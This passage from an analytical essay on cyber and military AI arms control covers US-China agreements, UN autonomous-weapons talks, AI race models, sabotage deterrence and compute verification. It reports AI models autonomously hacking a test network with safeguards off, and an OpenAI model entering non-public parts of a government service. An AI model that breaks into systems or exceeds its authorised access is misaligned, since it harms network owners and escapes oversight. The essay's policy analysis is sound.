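| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Attacker's chance if all repairs are in time | Attacker's chance if 80% are in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

When both sides search badly, the attacker finds little. When both search fairly well, the attacker will probably find something the defender missed. When both search almost perfectly, the defender also finds nearly everything. But the last column shows that the defender gains very little from this last improvement if a fifth of the repairs come too late. Better searching therefore helps defenders much more if they can also install repairs quickly.

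### What AI has done to the balance

In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models broke into it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost:

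| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network and had not planted a way in. Both Astra models came up with and tested their own ideas for breaking in, and built tools to do it. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, and that network had a planted route.

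The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, and that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The test therefore does not show that the models could stay hidden in a defended network, but it does show that an attacker who already has a foothold can attack a hardened network thoroughly for little money.

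AI has also made defence easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects attempted them.

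Each proof covers only part of what an attacker might try. For example, a proof that a library cannot crash does not stop an intruder with a stolen password. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from these libraries will not crash on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of chip and operating system. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, warn that a proof is only as good as its model of the software and its statement of what the software should do.

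That matters because attackers often use simple methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. Dave Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One of Lohn's arguments for offence suggests why. A defender who lets an AI system change a hospital's network has to worry about breaking it, while an attacker does not.

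So far the evidence from real networks resembles the last column of the table. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used only known weaknesses. Defenders' main problem in those cases was a failure to deal with them, which faster discovery does not solve.

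AI has changed the offence-defence balance more than it has changed any other condition for an agreement. Within a year it has made both attack and repair cheaper, while governments' reasons for wanting cyber weapons have changed much less. For now this probably favours attackers, because many organisations repair their systems slowly. It may later favour defenders, especially where they can replace old software with software that has been proved secure.

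The same change makes inspection more dangerous. The setup error in the Zero Energy test put the models in much the same position as a treaty inspector, inside the network but without a password, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. A government that admits inspectors must now assume that a rival's AI could exploit even a brief inspection. Proven software would give the inspectors fewer flaws to find, but they could still learn the network's layout and contents.

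AI may reduce one of the obstacles Borghard and Lonergan describe. They thought skill was easier to measure than code but hard to limit. AI models now have more of that skill, and developers can test the models and restrict their use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, found that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking problems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers only approved security users the version of GPT-6.2 that has fewer restrictions on hacking.

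This helps less with a rival's secret models, which outsiders cannot test. A test also shows only the least a model can do, since the model might do more with better instructions or more time. The NCSC says attackers already use cheap, capable models that anyone can download, which no developer can take back.

### What states have agreed

States have agreed on some rules for using cyber weapons. The UN first convened a group of government experts on the subject in 2004, but it failed to produce a report. Later groups did better, and in 2015 the fourth recommended a set of voluntary norms for peacetime. China-US Focus' *Is Cyber Arms Control Possible?* (2016) mentions three of them:

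- States should not attack certain civilian infrastructure, such as power supplies.
- They should help a state that asks for assistance during an attack.
- They should not interfere with the emergency teams that respond to attacks.

The norms faced a test within months, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia was already fighting Ukraine through separatist forces, so the attack was not a clear breach of a rule for peacetime. But the case shows that such a rule gives little protection when one side can dispute whether there is peace.

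The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, explain that members disagreed about how sovereignty, self-defence and countermeasures apply to cyber attacks, and that some thought it too early to decide. In July 2025 a later working group, open to all UN members, agreed to set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum for discussing the norms. It works by consensus, so any state can block a new rule.

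The United States and Russia also extended a hotline to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used it in 2016 to tell President Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace. Russian hackers got into a few American states' election systems, but Borghard and Lonergan say it is unclear whether they did so before or after the message, so the episode is little evidence of whether the hotline works.

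The most specific agreement came in September 2015, when President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The agreement did not rule out spying for national security. Nine months later, China-US Focus reported that commercial espionage had tapered off, but that it was unclear how much of the decline was due to the agreement. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption may explain some of the decline.

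The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was breaking the agreement. The following month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of theft from companies and said the campaign was linked to China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from good relations with Washington.

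The deal still suggests that economic punishment can work as enforcement when the victim can identify the hackers and trade matters to both sides. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit. China probably agreed partly to avoid the sanctions, and the United States did not need to reply with a cyber attack of its own.

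### Limiting targets instead of tools

Optimists reply that a treaty on cyber weapons fails only if it tries to limit the weapons themselves. Futter recommends narrow agreements that put certain targets or actions off limits, and Pleil and her colleagues also favour bans on certain actions. Such rules do not require a definition of a cyber weapon. They also need no inspectors, like the rule against destroying satellites that Vaynman and Volpe suggest.

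The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* points out that checking nuclear agreements once looked as hard as checking cyber agreements does now. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but better sensors led to agreements only when people also had new ideas about what to limit. The comparison supports limiting the use of cyber weapons more than limiting their possession. A nuclear test releases material that drifts across borders, while a cyber weapon leaves nothing for outsiders to detect until someone uses it.

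A limit on use leaves preparation unregulated. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The group had not damaged the networks, so China could have kept to a ban on damaging infrastructure in peacetime while preparing to disable it in a war.

Governments may become more willing to limit cyber weapons if they come to see their interests differently. Hansel, Mutschler and Dickow (2018), in *Taming cyber warfare*, compare cyber weapons with missile defences before the ABM Treaty. They attribute that treaty, which the superpowers agreed despite vague definitions and unequal gains, to "complex learning" about where their interests lay. They also saw signs of similar learning in cyber negotiations and thought it could lead to norms against some attacks,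 though probably not to a ban on the weapons.

The history of the ABM Treaty supports only part of this. Laird, for example, backed the treaty without coming to see missile defences as dangerous. Satellites could also check compliance with the treaty's limits on radars. Learning may convince governments that they would benefit from limiting cyber weapons, but it will not give them a way to check compliance.

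China-US Focus suggests that self-interest could lead states to respect a limit on using cyber weapons, because they are vulnerable themselves and cannot be sure what their own attacks will do. This is most plausible for targets where an attack could also harm the attacker. A country that corrupted the records of the world's banks might ruin its own banks, and one that disabled a rival's nuclear command system might provoke a nuclear launch.

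Rivals could forbid any intrusion into a few such targets, even for spying. The victim would then not have to guess an intruder's intent, which removes one of the worst problems of monitoring by hacking. It would still have to notice the intrusion and identify the intruder. Intelligence agencies would also have to stop looking inside the systems they most want to watch, so governments would agree only if they valued the safety of those systems more than the secrets in them.

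## What have rivals agreed about military AI, and why those things?

The United States and China have said that humans should control certain decisions, and they have promised to warn each other about serious incidents. Like the cyber norms of 2015, these steps cover only how governments use a technology, and rivals have not agreed to any limit on the military AI they may build.

### Human control, from nuclear launches to military operations

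American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account that Lonergan quotes. The statement covers only the final decision, so a government could let software judge whether an attack was under way and still comply.

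The next step came out of trade negotiations. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a regular dialogue and a way to report AI incidents. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi approved both proposals later that week.

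The two governments described the result in similar but not identical terms. The table draws on Lonergan, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*:

| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | AI dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI; preventing its misuse and abuse | Risks and benefits of SI |
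| Incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | A channel for SI incidents |
| Next round | In November | By November |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference may matter little unless officials have to decide whether a fault in an ordinary military program counts as an SI incident. Neither government has said publicly what counts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they also haven't said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

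At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an armed drone went off course near Taiwan, this military link might be more useful than one negotiated by finance officials.

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later the two governments had announced no separate date for the talks, and neither appears to have reported any talks since. After Shenzhen, Bessent described only one result, an understanding between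 Trump and Xi about human control of military decisions.

He described it in three ways in a single television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

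The first version might forbid a warship's guns from firing automatically at an incoming missile. Under the third, a general could order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. Neither government appears to have published a text showing which version the leaders meant. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

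### Autonomous weapons at the UN

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement under which states banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding agreement, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia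 argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, recorded how the proposed mandate changed over the week. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the main versions were:

| When | What the conference would ask its experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
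| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and only then will the members decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

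A consensus rule makes agreement unlikely in such a large group, even if nearly every member is willing. If each of 128 governments had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28%, compared with 98% for two governments. But chance does not explain the objections in Geneva, where two of the most powerful military states opposed the mandate. Though rivals, they shared an interest in avoiding a limit.

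Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would probably join. They would also be acting later than states did with blinding lasers, because armies already use AI to help choose targets in war.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a broader agreement, which it hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four aims of this "Manchester Compact":

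- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The compact concerns AI developers more than armed forces, so it would not replace the UN talks. But its second and third aims would require more openness than any agreement between the United States and China so far. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both countries' support. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

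### Why these steps and not others?

The steps that the United States and China have accepted cost them little and do not depend on inspection:

| Step | Status | Would it restrict a weapon that armies want? | Could a rival check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Agreed in 2024 | Hardly | No |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | No | Only partly, because it might never learn of an unreported incident |
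| Human involvement in major operations | An understanding, by Bessent's account | Hardly, on the loosest version | No |
| Comparing ways to test models | Expected, no result reported | No | It would see what the other side shared |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Blocked in November 2026 | Yes | Only with deep access to software |

Leaders have good reasons to keep machines from making nuclear decisions, whatever their rivals do. A computer's mistake could start a war that destroys a leader's own country, and few leaders want to give up control of their most powerful weapons. If keeping a promise is the better choice even when the other side breaks it, neither side needs to trust or inspect the other. But such a promise changes little, because both governments would probably have behaved the same way without it.

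Keeping people in the decision to launch nuclear weapons has a small drawback for a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its commanders were dead, although a few officers in a bunker still took part in the decision. A country with a small arsenal and poor early warning might be tempted to leave such officers out.

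Human control is a greater disadvantage on the battlefield. When an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the drone may have to choose its own target or miss, so an army that expects jamming would be less effective if it kept an operator in charge of every strike. Two of Bessent's three versions include the word "major", which excludes most such strikes, and the UN talks stalled over the weapons that carry them out.

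None of the steps changes the balance of power. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump approved the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

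Inspection would be very hard to arrange in any case. The requirement that a human approve a strike may be only a setting in the weapon's software, which its owner could change after the inspectors left. To check the setting, inspectors would also have to see code that might reveal how to defeat the weapon. This combination led Vaynman and Volpe to expect AI to fall in their dead zone.

Domestic politics also favours modest steps. According to Lawfare, governments have turned to non-binding measures as treaties have become harder to conclude or even keep, and in the United States such measures do not need Congress's approval. That makes them easier for a president to adopt, but the next president can drop them just as easily.

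### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan calls the September arrangements confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they lack verification and enforcement, and because they would not restrain either country's development of AI or alter the balance between the two. Under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition, they could count as both. Her underlying point, that nobody should treat the channel as a partial limit on AI, matters more than the label.

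She thinks the Cold War can help show what such measures might achieve, but that today's rivalry and the nature of AI create new difficulties and new opportunities. The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971 listed what each superpower had to report, but the AI channel has no published list of this kind. Governments also owned the weapons covered in 1971 and could order their officers to report accidents. Private companies build the most advanced AI models, and a government may not know what one of them has done.

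In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo noted that Washington and Moscow kept up professional contacts despite their hostility, through confidence-building measures that each could verify. An American captain could see whether a Soviet ship was keeping its distance. A promise to report software incidents is harder to verify, because a government that receives no reports cannot tell whether its rival had no incidents or concealed them.

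### Three objections

Critics can reasonably say that a pledge of human control means little if nobody can check it. Even an honest government could satisfy it in name only. Suppose a system proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve each. With a minute per target, the officer will probably come to accept whatever the system proposes, and so will control few of the decisions despite being involved in all of them. A stricter pledge could set a minimum time for review or require a second source of evidence, but a rival still could not confirm that officers followed it.

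Another worry is that a pledge may make the side that takes it more seriously complacent. If Washington believed that Chinese commanders would always wait for human approval, it might prepare too little for attacks at machine speed. There is little sign of this so far. When Bessent described the understanding, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The public may be easier to reassure than the armed forces. A government that has agreed to a vague principle can cite it when voters or other states ask for something firmer, and treaty supporters fear that the UN mandate will be used this way until 2028.

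The two governments also share only some of their worries about AI. Both see it as a source of military advantage and fear that it could make a crisis more dangerous. In an official 2021 paper on military AI, China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. But China's leaders also worry about the Communist Party's hold on power, so a chatbot's leak of politically damaging material might seem serious in Beijing and trivial in Washington.

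Evidence will not easily settle which dangers to address first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao cites the American scholar Sisson's observation that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of military AI crisis is. Xiao adds that confidence-building between the two countries has to overcome the security dilemma. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests that they start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where their interests differ least.

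### What a channel can do without a limit

These objections weaken the case for the pledges more than the case for the incident channel, which could help even if both countries kept building every weapon they wanted. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make an AI crisis less likely from measures that reduce the harm if one happens, and a channel belongs mainly to the second group.

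In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model accidentally entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese military network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government had sent it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria for reporting incidents, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

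How much an alert would help depends on whether the receiver believes it. Suppose China detects an intrusion by an American model and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It then either receives a message calling the intrusion an accident or hears nothing. The table shows how likely an attack should then seem, for different assumptions about American behaviour:

| Accidents that Washington reports in time | Attacks that it falsely calls accidents | Chance of an attack after a message | Chance of an attack after silence |
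|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 9% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 60% | 50% | 45% | 56% |

In the first row, the channel removes almost all of the doubt. In the last, where Washington often lies and often does not know what its companies' models have done, China learns almost nothing from it. Silence is also dangerous when China expects every accident to be reported. In the first two rows, a single unreported accident would look like certain proof of an attack, so a government should not promise to report everything unless it can.

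Two measures would make the channel more useful without limiting weapons. The governments could routinely report minor incidents, so that each had a record of honest messages before a crisis. They could also require their AI companies to tell them about accidents within hours, as the Manchester Compact's second aim implies. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these.

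Tsinghua CISS makes a similar case for small practical steps, arguing that sweeping agreements may be unrealistic while trust is so low. It cites the hotlines and other arrangements that the superpowers made at the height of their rivalry. The hotline proved useful in 1967, five years before the first limits on strategic weapons.

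## Could rivals agree to limit the most capable AI systems?

The steps that the United States and China have accepted so far leave both free to build whatever AI they can. A limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would require much more. Both countries would have to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would need a way to detect and respond to cheating.

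### Is the race lose-lose?

A race harms both sides if competitors neglect safety to get ahead and a disaster would hurt everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known model of this, which Stuart Armstrong and co-authors published in 2016. Each competitor has some technical ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a competitor down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The competitor with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

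In a disaster, everyone gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a competitor minds losing. If *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad for the loser as a disaster.

Suppose two competitors know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut corners if:

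*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader can foresee this, so it takes no more precautions than *d*/*e*. The chance of a disaster is then:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader ahead by 0.1 | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |

The danger is greatest when the competitors are close together and cannot bear to lose to each other.

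Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs. Players who fell behind were drawn to unsafe choices. Those choices raised only the player's own risk of a setback. Real competitors might have less reason to be careful, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

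### Would the winner take everything?

Some people expect that whichever country first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will dominate all the others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it first. The reasoning, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is that AI that improves itself might turn a small lead into an enormous one. The leader might then be able to find its rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence.

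Others doubt this. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and the view that spies would soon erase any lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

Governments' beliefs about this help determine which game they are playing. As in the earlier example of an AI race, let losing control have a payoff of −100 for each side and mutual restraint a payoff of 0. Now suppose that the two states are equally matched, and that each values winning at *W* and losing at −*W*. The risk of losing control is higher when both race, because each takes less care.

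| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk if one races / both race | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% / 2% | 8.9 | −2 | −10.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 10% / 15% | −1 | −15 | −19 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 10% / 20% | −1 | −20 | −19 | Holding back is always better |
| 100 | 10% / 15% | 80 | −15 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In every row, both states do better if they both hold back than if they both race. In the second row, a state will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the last row, where a lead is decisive, each state does better to race whatever its rival does, even though the danger from AI is the same. A state that expects to win easily may prefer a race even to mutual restraint.

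Nobody yet knows which row is closest to the truth. Rendall and colleagues note that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push for a decisive lead could provoke China into racing.

### When can rivals slow down together?

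Rivals who can watch each other's progress could slow down together and speed up again if either stopped holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, while its rival's racing cuts them by 10%. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster. A firm that slows down alone gives up about 10 points a year. In the simplest version of the model, these two figures mark the boundaries between three situations:

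| Yearly risk of disaster once AI outruns safety | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race, and both prefer it that way |
| 5% to 10% | Both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects |
| Above 10% | Both can hold back, and endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not |

The middle row works like a stag hunt, but secrecy can undermine mutual restraint because a firm that hides its newest models can build a lead before its rival reacts. With a 6% risk and profits discounted at 15% a year, restraint lasts only if the rival discovers hidden progress within about two years. With a 5.5% risk, the limit is about one year.

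*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that served their joint interests would extend the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

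The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from another group's scenario, so his figures are not forecasts. The figures also depend on safety researchers making good use of the delay. If nobody learned anything in the extra months, a slower pace could mean longer exposure to dangerous systems.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that does not trust its rival to hold back might threaten to wreck any attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so the state would disable the project first. If each side expects this, neither should try. The ways to disable a project range from covert sabotage and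 cyber attacks to missile strikes on data centres.

MAIM is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that it would slow both sides instead of speeding them up as a race does. But they doubt that it could halt progress permanently, and warn of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes.

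Some invented numbers show when the threat would be believable. Let a rival's decisive lead cost a state 100 and a nuclear war cost it 1,000. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is low enough:

| Chance that the rival's project succeeds | Chance that sabotage stops it | Highest risk of war worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% |

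A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is most believable when the project is close to success and still vulnerable, which creates pressure to act early. Protecting missiles makes a nuclear first strike less tempting, but a state that starts to protect its data centres gives its rival a reason to attack before the work is finished.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. They find it unclear whether cyber attacks would work, and hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

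Defenders of MAIM can reply that the first steps need not be violent. A state that loses a training run to an unexplained fault has lost money but can still defend itself, so it has little reason to start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might run a risk like that of the Cuban Missile Crisis if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But if progress is slow, there may be no such moment, and neither side of the debate has said what would count as a bid for dominance.

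In June 2026, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of an American national laboratory, mentioned MAIM in passing as a prominent example of military AI arms control. Their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argues from nuclear history and existing AI research, and reports no new experiments.

Arms control is a poor label for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Fujimoto and Benz define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous uses of AI, while MAIM relies on threats of sabotage. It would come closer to arms control if rivals agreed on which projects would provoke sabotage, or opened their data centres to show that they had no such projects.

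Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is unprepared for advanced military AI. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable test can show whether a model would recommend a disastrous escalation. Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying limits on the computing power used for military AI. Computing power can be measured, although the same chips can train a military model or a civilian one.

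### What could inspectors check?

An agreement would ideally ban only dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this is impossible for now, because people don't understand the dangers well enough to define them. It instead proposes checking that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs, in which a developer builds a model by processing huge amounts of data. Inspectors would first rule out computers too weak for such a run, including almost all personal computers. They would then check what the remaining chips were doing.

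Developers usually train the largest models with many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find sites that a state has not declared:

- satellite or aerial photographs, including infrared images
- records from the companies that supply data centres
- tracking of chips from one owner to the next
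- whistleblowers
- inspections of suspect sites

At declared sites, cameras could show whether anyone had removed or tampered with chips. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

Suppose a banned training run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days. A state with 5,000 hidden chips would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, which would give its rival a long time to find them. The old limits on battleships and large radars also gave rivals a long time to detect violations.

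Better algorithms weaken this protection. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, a hidden run started two years later would take only 500 days. A fixed limit on computing power would also allow more capable models each year. Inspectors cannot count algorithmic improvements, and a government could keep a new algorithm secret or steal one. Developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes satellite photographs less useful. Whistleblowers and records of chip sales would still help.

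Inspectors can do little about a finished model, since it is easy to copy and takes far less computing power to run than to train. A limit on training would therefore have to work before anyone built a dangerous model.

Large data centres are a dual-use technology. Like uranium plants, they are easy to find, but observers cannot tell from outside what they produce. The same chips may be used to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. Inspecting a data centre is also riskier than inspecting a uranium plant, because data centres may hold the secrets of banks, ministries and armed forces, as well as models worth stealing.

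States could reduce that risk by training large models only at separate sites. Devices attached to the chips could also report whether a training run broke the limit without revealing what the model was learning. They would resemble the X-ray device that American inspectors used at the Soviet missile plant. Both governments would need to trust the devices, and the host would need to be sure that they sent no other information.

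States do not yet have the technology to verify an agreement limiting AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent ways states could eventually check compliance, but finds that many of the tools do not yet exist or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Fujimoto and Benz say that a system for checking weapons across borders would need computers that every party trusted, which they call an unprecedented challenge. Governments could probably start counting chips and large sites much sooner than they could verify what happens inside them.

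### Proposals to slow down

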